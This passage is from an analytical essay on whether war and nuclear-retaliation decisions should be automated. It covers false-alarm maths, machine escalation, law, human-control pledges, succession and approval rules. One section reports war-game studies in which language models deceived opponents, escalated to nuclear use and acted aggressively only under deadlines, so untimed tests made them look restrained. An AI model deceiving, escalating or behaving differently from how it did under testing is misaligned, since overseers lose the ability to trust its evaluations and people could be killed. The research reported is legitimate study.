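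Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less hurried. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true and he died. This is probably the best argument for any dead hand, because the machine gives a human more time to decide. This argument applies less well to the American proposal, which in automatic mode would respond to missiles still in the air. Perimeter's sensors had to detect nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake for something else.

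The Soviet Union never announced the system, which limited any deterrent effect. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose that a real nuclear attack comes once in 1,000 years. A sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. It has 365 chances to err each year, however, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.9999^{365}$, or about 3.6 per cent. The chance of an attack that the sensor detects is $0.001 \times 0.95$, or about 0.1 per cent. If an alarm sounds during the year, the probability that it is real is therefore

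$$\frac{0.00095}{0.00095 + 0.999 \times 0.0358} \approx 0.026.$$

In other words, about one alarm in 39 would be real. A machine that relied on this sensor every day for fifty years would have about an 84 per cent chance of launching by mistake at least once, and about a 5 per cent chance of ever facing a real attack. Switching it to automatic only in crises would help a good deal. If it spent ten days a year in that mode, the chance of a mistaken launch over fifty years would fall to about 5 per cent. But false alarms may be more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and testing each other's defences. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attack.)

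A second sensor can make an alarm much more likely to be real. American warning centres already check satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, against radar, which detects the missile itself. In the War on the Rocks proposal, several algorithms of different designs would also have to agree before an alert went forward, and any disagreement would bring in a person. Suppose that the second sensor is as good as the first and that the machine acts only if both report an attack on the same day. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on one day in 100 million, and about 99.6 per cent of joint alarms will be real. However, the pair will miss almost 10 per cent of real attacks, compared with 5 per cent for one sensor.

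The improvement depends almost entirely on the errors being unrelated. The next table shows what happens if some of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second.

| False alarms that both sensors share | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|
| only by coincidence (1 in 10,000) | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 71% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% |
| all of them | 2.5% |

If the two sensors share even one false alarm in a hundred, more than a quarter of joint alarms are false. A similar failure occurred on 9 November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system. Screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack, and the centres seemed to confirm one another because they were all displaying the same false data. Officers who checked the satellites and radars directly found no missiles.

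Algorithms with different designs may still share errors if they learned from the same data. An enemy could also deceive both sensors, or destroy the radars first so that a machine waiting for two reports never gets the second. A programmer could let the machine act on one sensor when the other stops reporting, but the single-sensor figure of 2.6 per cent would then apply again.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and ground radars later found nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. A machine that required radar confirmation would also have held back, so the incident is weaker evidence than people often suggest that machines should not make such decisions. Petrov reasoned partly that a real first strike would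 use far more than five missiles. A programmer could turn that into a rule, but it would work poorly against decapitation, since an attack on a few command bunkers might involve only a handful of missiles. Petrov could have reconsidered if he had known of such a plan, but somebody would have had to change the machine's rule.

### When two machines answer each other

One automatic reply can set off another. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by Deeks in which two states send out armed underwater vehicles. State A's vehicles approach State B's and use sonar to identify them. State B has trained its vehicles to jam any unfamiliar sonar, while A has trained its own to treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles treat the warning shots as an attack, fire back and sink A's vehicles. Each rule seems defensible by itself, and each state might have tested its vehicles thoroughly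 without testing them against the other's.

Such an exchange grows if each side replies with more force than it received, and dies out if each replies with less. This is Schelling's condition for fear that feeds on itself, applied to machines. If each machine uses 20 per cent more force, the tenth reply is $1.2^{10}$ (about six) times as strong as the first attack, and if each uses 20 per cent less, it is about a tenth as strong. Even machines meant to reply with equal force can escalate, because if each overestimates the force it received by 10 per cent, the tenth reply is about 2.6 times as strong as the first attack. Deeks and her co-authors' limit on automated self-defence, the lowest force that stops the attack, is therefore safer than a rule of equal retaliation.

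Speed makes escalation harder to stop. Deeks and colleagues compare the danger to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automatic trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes. A Chicago exchange then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Two hostile states have no market operator to stop both sides at once, so whichever paused first would have to trust the other's machine to pause as well.

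A third party could also start the exchange deliberately. An attacker who knew its victim had automatic defences could route a cyber attack through another country's power stations or hospitals. Those defences would strike back at the systems there, giving the innocent country a reason to retaliate. Deeks and her co-authors suggest the attacker might add forged videos and messages that seemed to show the innocent country preparing for war.

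Keeping a person in the decision would help, but perhaps not enough. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagined a "flash war" between the United States and China in which neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, yet leaders on both sides approve a limited nuclear exchange and nobody can work out afterwards what caused it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test a machine in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, among OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower through crises that ranged from tests of an alliance to threats to the regime's survival.

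On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more violent one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and only that player was told that it was unintended.

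The models often deceived each other and reasoned at length about what the other believed. They did not treat nuclear weapons as taboo. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. All-out nuclear attack was rare but did occur.

Time limits changed the results sharply. Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve did. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself. The game counts are calculated from Payne's percentages and match results.

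| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant that it was about to lose. A government that tested this model only without time limits would have thought it restrained. But the main reason for automating a decision on war is a shortage of time, so the government would then have used the model in the conditions where it behaved differently.

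A simpler experiment found a weaker effect. In "The Prompt War" (2025), Maxim Chupilkin asked models whether to launch a military intervention in 640 versions of a scenario, and ran each version 100 times. Strong public support at home and a high chance of success did most to make the models intervene. Expected deaths, economic damage and foreign condemnation had about half as much influence. A closing window of opportunity mattered only in combination with other factors. The difference may be because Chupilkin's models answered a single question, whereas Payne's dealt with a worsening position over many turns.

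Fewer studies compare models with people. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models behaved more aggressively than the experts, according to Payne, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected what they did. Assaad and Williams cite an earlier war game in which AI systems were poor at understanding the signals people use to deter each other, which made escalation more likely.

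All these results depend heavily on the set-up. Payne's contrast would be noticeably weaker if a few games had ended differently. His program also declared a winner every time, which may have led the models to value winning more than a real government would. A model may also recognise that a crisis is fictional and play it as a game. All three of Payne's models now have successors. Lowther and McGiffin want narrow algorithms that match attacks to prepared responses, so their system may not share a language model's failings.

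The main difficulty is that nobody has a record of correct decisions to compare the models' decisions with. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no training data for fighting nuclear wars. A simulation can reveal that a model is unpredictable or changes its behaviour under a deadline, and either is a good reason not to use it. But no number of simulations in which the model stays peaceful could establish that it would act well in a real crisis.

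### Advice that nobody questions

Governments are much more likely to use AI for advice than to put it in command. A person would still be in charge, but may do little more than approve the AI's advice. People tend to follow a computer's answer even when their own judgement or experience suggests a different one, which psychologists call automation bias. Deeks and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in decisions on war, because an official who wrongly overrules a warning may be responsible for a catastrophe.

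A frightened leader who saw "95 per cent detection rate" next to an alarm could easily think there was a 95 per cent chance of attack. In the false-alarm calculation, the true chance was 2.6 per cent. Deeks and her co-authors want systems to display the reasons for an alert instead of a bare percentage. A leader who saw that an alert rested on satellite pictures of troop movements could weigh that evidence against, say, a private message from the other government.

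Deference to AI seems to vary with how much people know about it. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A president who has had a short briefing on a new system might belong to the middle group, although the participants did not face the fear of a real alert. Erskine and Miller also describe an experiment by Paul Lushenko, which found that senior American officers' trust in strategic AI varied with the system's features.

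Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often compete, and that each might build its own machine to advise on going to war. A president could then receive contradictory recommendations with no way of checking any of them. The disagreement might discourage blind deference, but it would use up time.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, objects that software can make a question of judgement look like a calculation. A machine asked in 2011 whether NATO could defeat the Libyan government would have correctly predicted a quick victory, but its answer might not have covered what would happen to Libya afterwards. Renic admits that people have a dismal record too, since revenge, fear and overconfidence have led to many reckless wars. The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise,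 is more hopeful and thinks advisory systems could help tired or emotional commanders compare options. A leader on the fifth day of a crisis might well need that help.

### Whether a leader may hand over the decision

Under existing law, an officer given authority by a president answers to superiors and courts and can refuse an unlawful order. Even so, Deeks told UVA Law that such delegations can weaken civilian command, lead to acts the president did not intend, and hide who made the decision. She treats automated self-defence as a possible delegation of the same kind, to a machine, and says any state considering it must check its own law on who may decide to use force.

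It is unclear whether American law allows a president to let a machine decide to go to war. The general statute on presidential delegation allows presidents to delegate their legal functions to heads of departments and agencies, and to officials whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, and a machine is plainly neither. But the statute doesn't limit whatever inherent power presidents have to delegate, and that power might cover military command.

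Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal would leave a large part of the decision on war to the machine, even if the president chose every response personally. To match a real attack to the closest scenario, the machine would have to judge who attacked, with what weapons and how badly. If the condition were simple, the machine would arguably decide nothing and merely carry out a conditional order. A landmine works in much the same way, and few people would say that a soldier delegates a decision to it.

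International law has a separate test, Webster's standard of 1842, for force used before an attack arrives. The standard arose after British forces crossed the Niagara River at night in 1837 and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Webster required the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

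A machine might seem ideally suited to Webster's test, which describes the emergency but doesn't specify that a person must recognise it. An automatic gun that shoots down a missile seconds before impact easily meets the test, because there is no alternative and the gun destroys only the missile.

But a machine never deliberates, even when there is time, so its speed doesn't show that the emergency left no time for deliberation. If it strikes two seconds after detecting an attack that won't arrive for an hour, the state had most of an hour to think. A lawful system would have to estimate how long the state's leaders had and pass the decision to them whenever that was enough. It would also have to consider other "means", such as a warning or a telephone call. A state that had chosen to leave its leaders out of the decision could hardly argue afterwards that they had no chance to deliberate.

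Recognising an imminent attack is difficult. Deeks and colleagues think that algorithms can detect cyber attacks fairly well, because such attacks leave patterns in network traffic. Conventional attacks are rare and differ greatly, so algorithms have little to learn from. States also bluff, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s without invading again. Finding the culprit can take even longer. South Korea needed several weeks to conclude that North Korea had sunk one of its warships in 2010.

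A state retaliating after a decapitation attack needn't prove that the attack was imminent, because it has already happened. Its reply must still be necessary for defence and proportionate to that purpose, and punishment alone doesn't qualify. Programmers would have to turn these disputed ideas into code and revise it whenever a new government interpreted them differently. The problem is harder for a nuclear reply, because the International Court of Justice could not decide in 1996 whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake.

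Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake excuses a state. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States defended the act as a reasonable error in self-defence, and several governments seemed to accept that reasoning. If the same standard applied to machines, a state might escape blame by showing that it had tested its system thoroughly, including against hackers and another state's machines. The state would still have to explain itself to its allies and its own public, who would probably not accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to," as Deeks and her co-authors put it.

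### Promises of human control

Governments have largely rejected automating nuclear decisions, at least in public. Erskine and Miller found very little interest anywhere in fully automating them, and list a series of commitments.

| Date | Who made it | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | keep human control of nuclear decisions |
| 2022, repeated in 2024 | United States | a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
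| September 2024 | 61 states, at a summit in Seoul | human control and involvement in actions critical to nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | humans, not AI, decide on nuclear use |

AI Frontiers reports that Congress also called for a human in the loop in the fiscal 2025 defence act. The Seoul document is not legally binding, and the others are mostly statements of policy that a later government could change. Russia and North Korea joined none of the international statements, and North Korea's 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike.

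These promises would be hard for inspectors to check, because the switch from manual to automatic might be a single setting in a secret program, like the sensitivity of Schelling's radar stations. A government could also gain little from keeping its promise if the person in the loop had only ninety seconds to decide and one recommendation to consider. The public accounts of the agreement between Biden and Xi also don't settle who decides when a president is dead, a question Jordan Schneider raised with two former officials in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

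The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller describe the decision to start a conventional war as a blind spot in international regulation. The Seoul document begins to address it by mentioning miscalculation, escalation and the UN Charter, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. But a state could still let a machine fire the first conventional missile at a nuclear-armed enemy without breaking any of these promises. A promise about AI might not cover every automatic nuclear system either, because Perimeter, for example, needed only sensors, radios and fixed rules.

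## Keeping the decision in human hands after a surprise attack

A promise to keep humans in control helps only if someone with authority survives an attack and can communicate with the forces. Governments have been building arrangements short of delegation to keep the decision with people since the 1940s, although the third premise of the argument for delegation is that no such arrangement would work.

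### Naming successors

A line of succession gives a country longer to decide, because someone still has the authority to do so if the leader is killed. Eighteen officials can succeed an American president, starting with the vice president and the Speaker of the House. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was the British defence ministry's senior official for nuclear command policy, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister can order a nuclear launch in Britain, but that in a crisis he or she may nominate deputies who can order one if the prime minister dies.

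Adding successors is safer than giving more officers authority in advance. Thirty-one provincial commanders could all misuse their authority on the same day, but only one of the eighteen Americans in the line of succession can hold the president's powers at a time. The main cost of adding successors is bodyguards, secure telephones and briefings for people who will probably never need them.

Succession works badly when people are unsure who is next in command. On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Reagan while Vice President Bush was in Texas, and Bush flew back on an aircraft without a secure voice link to Washington. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters he was in control at the White House and misstated the order of succession. FBI agents took the president's clothes as evidence, along with the card he would have used to identify himself when ordering a nuclear strike.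 Bush landed that evening and no harm came of it. But if the Soviet Union had attacked that afternoon, officers might have had to work out whose orders to follow.

An attacker may also kill successors faster than the other side can install them. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Lebanon's Hezbollah, in an underground headquarters in September 2024, and killed his expected successor in another bunker about a week later. Hezbollah didn't name a new leader until the end of October. It kept fighting meanwhile and accepted a ceasefire in November, so it remained able to make decisions despite the gap. Hezbollah isn't a state, but few states have faced such a persistent effort to kill successive leaders.

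### Keeping leaders apart

Naming successors does little good if they all die together, so the United States keeps one cabinet member away when the president addresses Congress. Keeping leaders apart extends the same part of the available time as naming successors does, and it makes each successor's survival less dependent on the others'.

Poland lost many of its leaders in an accident in April 2010, when an aircraft carrying an official delegation crashed near Smolensk in Russia. The crash killed President Lech Kaczyński, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force. Succession worked even though these leaders were travelling together: the speaker of parliament became acting president within hours, and deputies took over the military commands. In August 2025 an Israeli strike on a gathering in Yemen killed the prime minister of the Houthi government and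 several of his ministers, but the movement's leader was elsewhere and survived.

Keeping leaders apart makes it harder for them to argue with one another. Kennedy's advisers settled on a blockade of Cuba over days of meetings in person. Video calls are a poorer substitute, and an enemy may be listening. A less disruptive precaution is to separate only the few people who could succeed one another and let everyone else meet as usual. This separation has to be routine, because dispersing only after a warning gives no protection against a surprise attack.

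### Protecting command posts and communications

A surviving successor must also be able to reach the forces. From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board who could pass on orders if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Britain has several protected sites in and around London from which a prime minister can send a firing order. The main one is a bunker deep beneath the defence ministry, which Gower says is designed to survive long enough to carry out a response. Orders can travel to a submarine by several routes, and he says at least one would survive even a devastating nuclear attack.

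When these arrangements protect a leader, they give that leader more time to decide. They also keep a successor from spending hours looking for a working radio, and they reduce what an enemy gains by striking first. But keeping aircraft airborne around the clock for 29 years took many crews and a lot of fuel, and the United States stopped when the Cold War ended.

Backup communication links can share a weak point. On 24 November 1961 the headquarters of the American bomber force lost contact with the air defence command in Colorado and with the missile warning radar in Greenland. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews prepared to take off. The alarm ended after the crew of an aircraft near the radar reported that the base was still there. A machine programmed to treat the loss of both links as evidence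 of attack would have counted this failure as evidence.

Peter Hennessy, the historian who wrote *The Secret State*, found a British plan from the same period for reaching Prime Minister Harold Macmillan when he was travelling by car. The Automobile Association, a motorists' club, would use its radio network to tell his driver to find a telephone box. Officials discussed whether the driver should carry four pennies for the call.

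Gower reports that in more than fifty years the modern system never failed to deliver a test firing message to a submarine. He helped run the system, so he is not impartial, and he acknowledges that nobody can test all of it under the conditions that would follow a nuclear attack. The record is good evidence that the equipment works in peacetime, but much weaker evidence of how well a government could use it after such an attack.

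### Forces that can wait for an order

Missile submarines are the best-known forces that could survive a period with no one in authority. Britain always keeps one of its four at sea, in deep ocean where an enemy would struggle to find it. Its missiles have had no targets set since 1994, and it is normally at several days' notice to fire, though a prime minister can shorten that in a crisis without the enemy noticing. A government that thought it had to retaliate within minutes could not run its nuclear forces this way.

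Gower also says that officials would advise a prime minister who had any doubt to hold back the firing order until the last safe moment. Nobody can recall or redirect the missile after launch, and a message cancelling an earlier order might not arrive.

This protection is expensive. Britain needs four submarines and their crews to be sure of keeping one on patrol, and some recent patrols have reportedly lasted around 200 days. Relying on a single submarine also leaves Britain vulnerable to accidents and malfunctions. In February 2009 HMS *Vanguard* collided with a French missile submarine in the Atlantic, apparently because each was too quiet for the other to detect, though both returned to port. British test launches of the missile failed in 2016 and 2024. The maker has a long record of successful American tests, but that is only partly reassuring when Britain has just one submarine at sea.

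Conventional forces can be made harder to destroy by moving and dispersing them. Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and mobile air defence batteries shortly before Russia's invasion in February 2022, and most of them survived the first strikes, though the batteries could do little to defend the country while they were on the road. During the Cold War, the Swedish air force planned to fly from stretches of ordinary highway, which meant spreading fuel, weapons and mechanics across the country. Iran lost missile launchers in 2025 because it could neither hide them nor move them fast enough.

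### Britain's letters of last resort

If an attack killed the prime minister and every deputy, a British submarine commander could still have the prime minister's instructions. Each new prime minister receives a briefing soon after taking office and writes a letter to the commanders of the four submarines. According to Forces News, the letters are handwritten and identical, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe. As far as outsiders know, a letter can contain one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible.

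Only the prime minister knows what the letter contains. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, Tom Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the defence ministry had told a requester in 2026 that it held no information on the options. Gower argues that secrecy itself deters, because an enemy can't rule out retaliation whatever the prime minister wrote. A prime minister who would never retaliate can therefore keep most of the deterrent by keeping that decision secret.

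The instruction "Use your own judgement" predelegates the decision to the commander. "Retaliate" is closer to a conditional order, written months or years earlier by somebody who could not know who would attack or why. In either case, a person has to establish that the condition holds. Gower says that the commander may open the letter only after a long and exhaustive process with many stages. One step is reputedly to check whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The commander has time to be thorough because the submarine is likely to survive while he checks.

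The letter provides a decision after everyone entitled to make one has died, and the submarine keeps the forces available until somebody has established that the government is gone. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic system would act while enemy missiles were in the air, whereas Britain relies on a person who has days to look for reasons not to carry out the instructions.

Britain's system carries two risks besides the expense of the submarines. The submarines have no physical or electronic locks that need a code from London, and each must carry everything needed for a launch. A crew could therefore fire without authority if enough of its members agreed to break the rules, and Britain relies on procedures and crew selection to prevent this. A very long failure of communications might also persuade an isolated commander that the country had been destroyed.

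Nobody has ever had to open one of the letters, so there is no record of whether they work, but there is evidence that the choice is real. Denis Healey, who would have stood in for the prime minister in the 1960s, said in a 2008 BBC programme that he would not have retaliated. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have given the order if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself.

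### Laws for the first hours of an attack

Norway and Denmark wrote their rules after the German invasions of 9 April 1940. Some Norwegian officers surrendered without fighting because no orders reached them, and the plan for partial mobilisation relied on call-up notices sent by post. In Denmark, a German troopship landed soldiers in Copenhagen's harbour after sailing past a fort outside the city that did not fire.

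Norway's directive of June 1949, which used to hang on the walls of military offices, requires officers to resist an armed attack with all available forces. It defines an attack as the unapproved entry of foreign forces that clearly have hostile intentions or use force against Norwegian troops. If an attacker has killed or captured the king or the government, an attack anywhere in the country triggers full mobilisation. Officers must ignore orders to surrender from captured leaders and keep fighting even if the enemy threatens to bomb civilians. The Norwegian government has since explained that the armed forces' task of meeting an external attack is based on international law and doesn't require a Norwegian statute.

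The rule was nearly tested in June 1968, when Soviet tanks and artillery massed along Norway's northern border for several days. The commander of the border garrison called in his reserves, but his troops did not fire because the Soviet forces stayed on their own side.

Denmark's 1952 rule tells troops under attack to fight "without waiting for or seeking orders" (English wording from LBC), even if commanders don't know whether war has been declared. In January 2026, after President Trump had threatened to take Greenland, the defence ministry confirmed that the rule was still in force and would apply to an attack by American troops (Brezar 2026, *Danish soldiers would shoot back if invaded, government confirms*). The Arctic Command, Denmark's military headquarters in Greenland, would judge whether an incident was an attack.

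That judgement could have been difficult because the United States already had a base on the island and was Denmark's ally, so the arrival of American soldiers did not by itself mean an invasion. The government also did not rely only on the 1952 rule. Politis' *Denmark Prepared for Potential US Invasion of Greenland, Report Says* relays a Danish broadcaster's account of a separate order, dated 13 January, for a defensive operation in Greenland. With some days of warning, Danish leaders could decide what their troops should do, and the 1952 rule remained as a backup.

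Sweden's best-known rule mainly concerns orders to stop fighting. A brochure that the authorities first sent to households in 1943, and have updated several times since, warns that any report that resistance is to cease is false. This protects the public against enemy broadcasts and leaders speaking under duress, but it doesn't authorise anybody to start shooting. The constitution lets the government use the armed forces against an attack, and it forbids the government and parliament to take decisions in occupied territory. In war, a committee of parliament can act for the whole chamber. The brochure's warning makes no exception for a genuine ceasefire, so a free government would have to convince people that its order to stop was real.

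Under Article 115a of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, parliament normally has to determine, by two-thirds of the votes cast, that the country is under attack or about to be. If parliament can't meet in time, a smaller Joint Committee decides by the same majority. If an attack leaves the responsible bodies unable to decide at once, paragraph 4 treats the determination as made "at the time the attack began", and the federal president announces that time when he can.

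Parliament may declare a state of defence when an attack is imminent, but the fiction in paragraph 4 applies only when armed force is already being used against German territory. A warning, whether true or false, is not enough. The fiction mainly puts the emergency rules into force and passes military command from the defence minister to the chancellor. It doesn't order a counter-attack or give anyone the chancellor's powers if the chancellor is dead, though the Joint Committee can elect a new one. If federal bodies can't act, the governments of the German states may use the federal border police and direct civilian authorities, but they cannot command the army. Parliament can end the state of defence at any time.

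In the United States, the distinction between defence and starting a war dates from the convention that wrote the constitution. On 17 August 1787 the delegates debated a draft giving Congress the power to "make" war. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry moved to change the word to "declare", so that the president could repel sudden attacks. Roger Sherman said that the president should be able "to repel and not to commence war". In 1863 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a president must resist an invasion without waiting for Congress.

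The War Powers Resolution of 1973 recognises the president's authority to send forces into hostilities without a declaration of war or authorisation from Congress only in an emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces. Presidents have never accepted that list as complete. President Truman had already fought in Korea without asking Congress, and President Obama bombed Libya in 2011 without its approval. Lawyers also disagree about how far into the attacker's country the power to repel an attack extends. That power belongs to the president and any lawful successor, so by itself it doesn't settle what a general may do when all of them are missing.

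| Rule | When it applies | What it permits | What it leaves to political leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1949 | an armed attack on Norway | resistance and mobilisation | starting a war elsewhere |
| Denmark, 1952 | an attack on Danish territory | immediate fighting by the forces attacked | any war Denmark would start |
| Sweden, household brochure | an attack on Sweden | ignoring reports that resistance is over | using the forces, and declaring war |
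| Germany, Article 115a(4) | an attack under way, with federal bodies unable to decide | the state of defence, without a vote | acting on an imminent threat |
| United States, power to repel | a sudden attack | a presidential response before Congress votes | beginning a war, which needs Congress |

All five leave the choice to start a war with the government or the legislature. Norway's directive comes closest to deciding on war in advance, since it commits the country to keep fighting even when resistance looks hopeless, but it applies only once an attacker has invaded. The rules also depend on people to recognise an attack. A Danish officer, for example, might have to decide whether the allies coming ashore were invading.

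### Whether many approvals invite decapitation

Some reformers want more people to agree before a state uses force. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) calls for extra checks in nuclear command and strategic planning, because machines may otherwise push officials past the point where diplomacy can work. The paper does not fully support its claims about how fast decisions have become. In 2018 the American scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the secretary of defence and the attorney general to confirm a president's order for the first use of nuclear weapons.

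One objection to such rules is that an enemy could learn from them whom to kill. If nine people must all agree, the death of any one of them prevents a lawful order. Whether this objection holds depends on how many approvals the rule requires and how the approvers could die.

Suppose that each of nine people has a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack and staying in contact, and that these chances are independent. One person deciding alone is available 70 per cent of the time. All nine are available only $0.7^9$, or about 4 per cent, of the time. If any five are enough, the chance is

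$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{\,9-k} \approx 0.90.$$

The sum is the chance that at least five of the nine survive. A majority rule is therefore more likely than reliance on one leader to leave the state able to decide, even though it requires five approvals instead of one.

A more effective attack can remove this advantage, because requiring a majority helps only when each person is more likely than not to survive. If each has an even chance, five or more survivors are as likely as four or fewer, so the chance that a majority survives is 50 per cent, the same as for one person. If each has a 40 per cent chance, it falls to about 27 per cent.

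Alternates help far more than changing the number of approvals. If every seat has two alternates in other places, a seat goes empty only if all three people are lost. If each person has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, the probability of losing all three is $0.3^3$, or 2.7 per cent.

| Who must be available (invented survival rates) | 70% survival each | 50% survival each |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 50% |
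| All nine people | 4% | 0.2% |
| Any five of nine people | 90% | 50% |
| One seat with two alternates | 97% | 88% |
| All nine seats, each with two alternates | 78% | 30% |
| Any five of nine seats, each with two alternates | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

To block a majority with alternates, an attacker would have to kill or isolate all fifteen people entitled to fill five of the seats. If each person has a 70 per cent chance of being available, a group with alternates is more likely to be able to act than a single leader without them, even if all nine seats must agree. But a single leader with two alternates already has a 97 per cent chance of being able to act, so a state that cares only about that has little reason to add approvers. It would add them to guard against a rash or mistaken order, and judging by these figures, it could do so without losing much availability.

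All of that depends on independence. If the 27 people gather in one building, and the building has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, the group's chance is 70 per cent as well. The other 26 people have added nothing. A shared communications network does similar damage. Let $s$ be the chance that one failure cuts off everybody, and $P$ the chance of a quorum when the network works. The state can then decide with probability

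$$(1-s)P.$$

If $s$ is 0.2, the result can't exceed 80 per cent, however many alternates the government appoints. Spending on a second network that shares no relay stations with the first would help more than naming another nine deputies.

The table also accounts for who is available but not for how they vote. If exactly five of nine members survive and the rule requires five approvals, each survivor has a veto. Germany's Joint Committee could face this problem because its two-thirds majority must also include more than half of all its members, including the dead and missing. A rule that counted only survivors would be easier to satisfy, but it might tempt a faction to declare its opponents missing.

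Governments can remove much of the incentive to kill the people who must approve a war by requiring their approval only for starting or greatly widening one. Danish troops don't need a cabinet vote to defend themselves, so killing the cabinet would not stop them. Betts and Waxman's proposal likewise covers only the first use of nuclear weapons, not a reply to a nuclear attack. A state that required nine signatures for nuclear retaliation would have a real problem, particularly if its weapons could not survive until all nine people had signed.

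### Successors without authority or information

A lawful successor may still have trouble persuading others to obey. The Speaker of the House is next in line after the American vice president and may belong to the opposing party. Two law professors, Akhil and Vikram Amar, argued in 1995 that the constitution doesn't allow members of Congress to be in the line of succession. If they are right, the presidency would pass to the secretary of state instead. A general who received conflicting orders from the Speaker and the secretary after a surprise attack could hardly wait for a court to rule.

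Norway had rival claimants to power in 1940. On the evening of 9 April Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small fascist party, announced on the radio that he had formed a government and ordered the mobilisation to stop. The same day, parliament met outside Oslo and gave the lawful government broad powers to act until it could meet again. The vote gave Norwegians a reason to regard one government as theirs, though it did not get orders to every unit. Rules that people know before a crisis protect better against a usurper than an announcement made during it.

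Successors may also know too little. When Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945, he knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb. He received his first full briefing thirteen days later, a delay that was possible because the bomb was not ready. A successor in a nuclear crisis would need to know within minutes what the country's forces could do and what the enemy had been offered. Regular briefings would help, though they would give more people access to the country's most sensitive secrets. An officer with sealed instructions would have the same gaps in his knowledge, and a machine would have only the information its designers had included. A successor's ignorance is therefore a poor reason to prefer either of them, since a successor can ask questions.

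Dispersing ministers is easier to arrange than to maintain. Ministers who must stay apart make all decisions more slowly, including those about diplomacy that might prevent an attack. They also tend to start meeting in person again after months without trouble. Governments could instead move some routine powers to other bodies. A Danish civil preparedness bill from 1959, printed in the parliamentary record, *Folketingstidende*, let ministers designate other bodies to exercise central authorities' powers in war or when war threatened. A county office can ration fuel without deciding whether the country should fight, so the surviving ministers have fewer urgent questions to settle.

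### Small states

Small states have fewer of these options. Tallinn, Estonia's capital, is about 200 kilometres from the Russian border, and any bunker in Estonia is close to Russian missiles. A country of that size cannot field missile submarines, but it can send members of its government abroad. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the emir escaped to Saudi Arabia, and his government worked from a hotel there until the country's liberation. It kept Kuwait's seat at the United Nations and could ask other states for help. Norway's king and cabinet governed in exile from London for most of the Second World War.

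A government in exile can make alliances, authorise resistance and decide whether to accept peace terms, but it can't direct a company defending a bridge in the first hour. Small states therefore have the best case for a standing order like Denmark's, which covers that hour and leaves later decisions about the war to whoever reaches safety.
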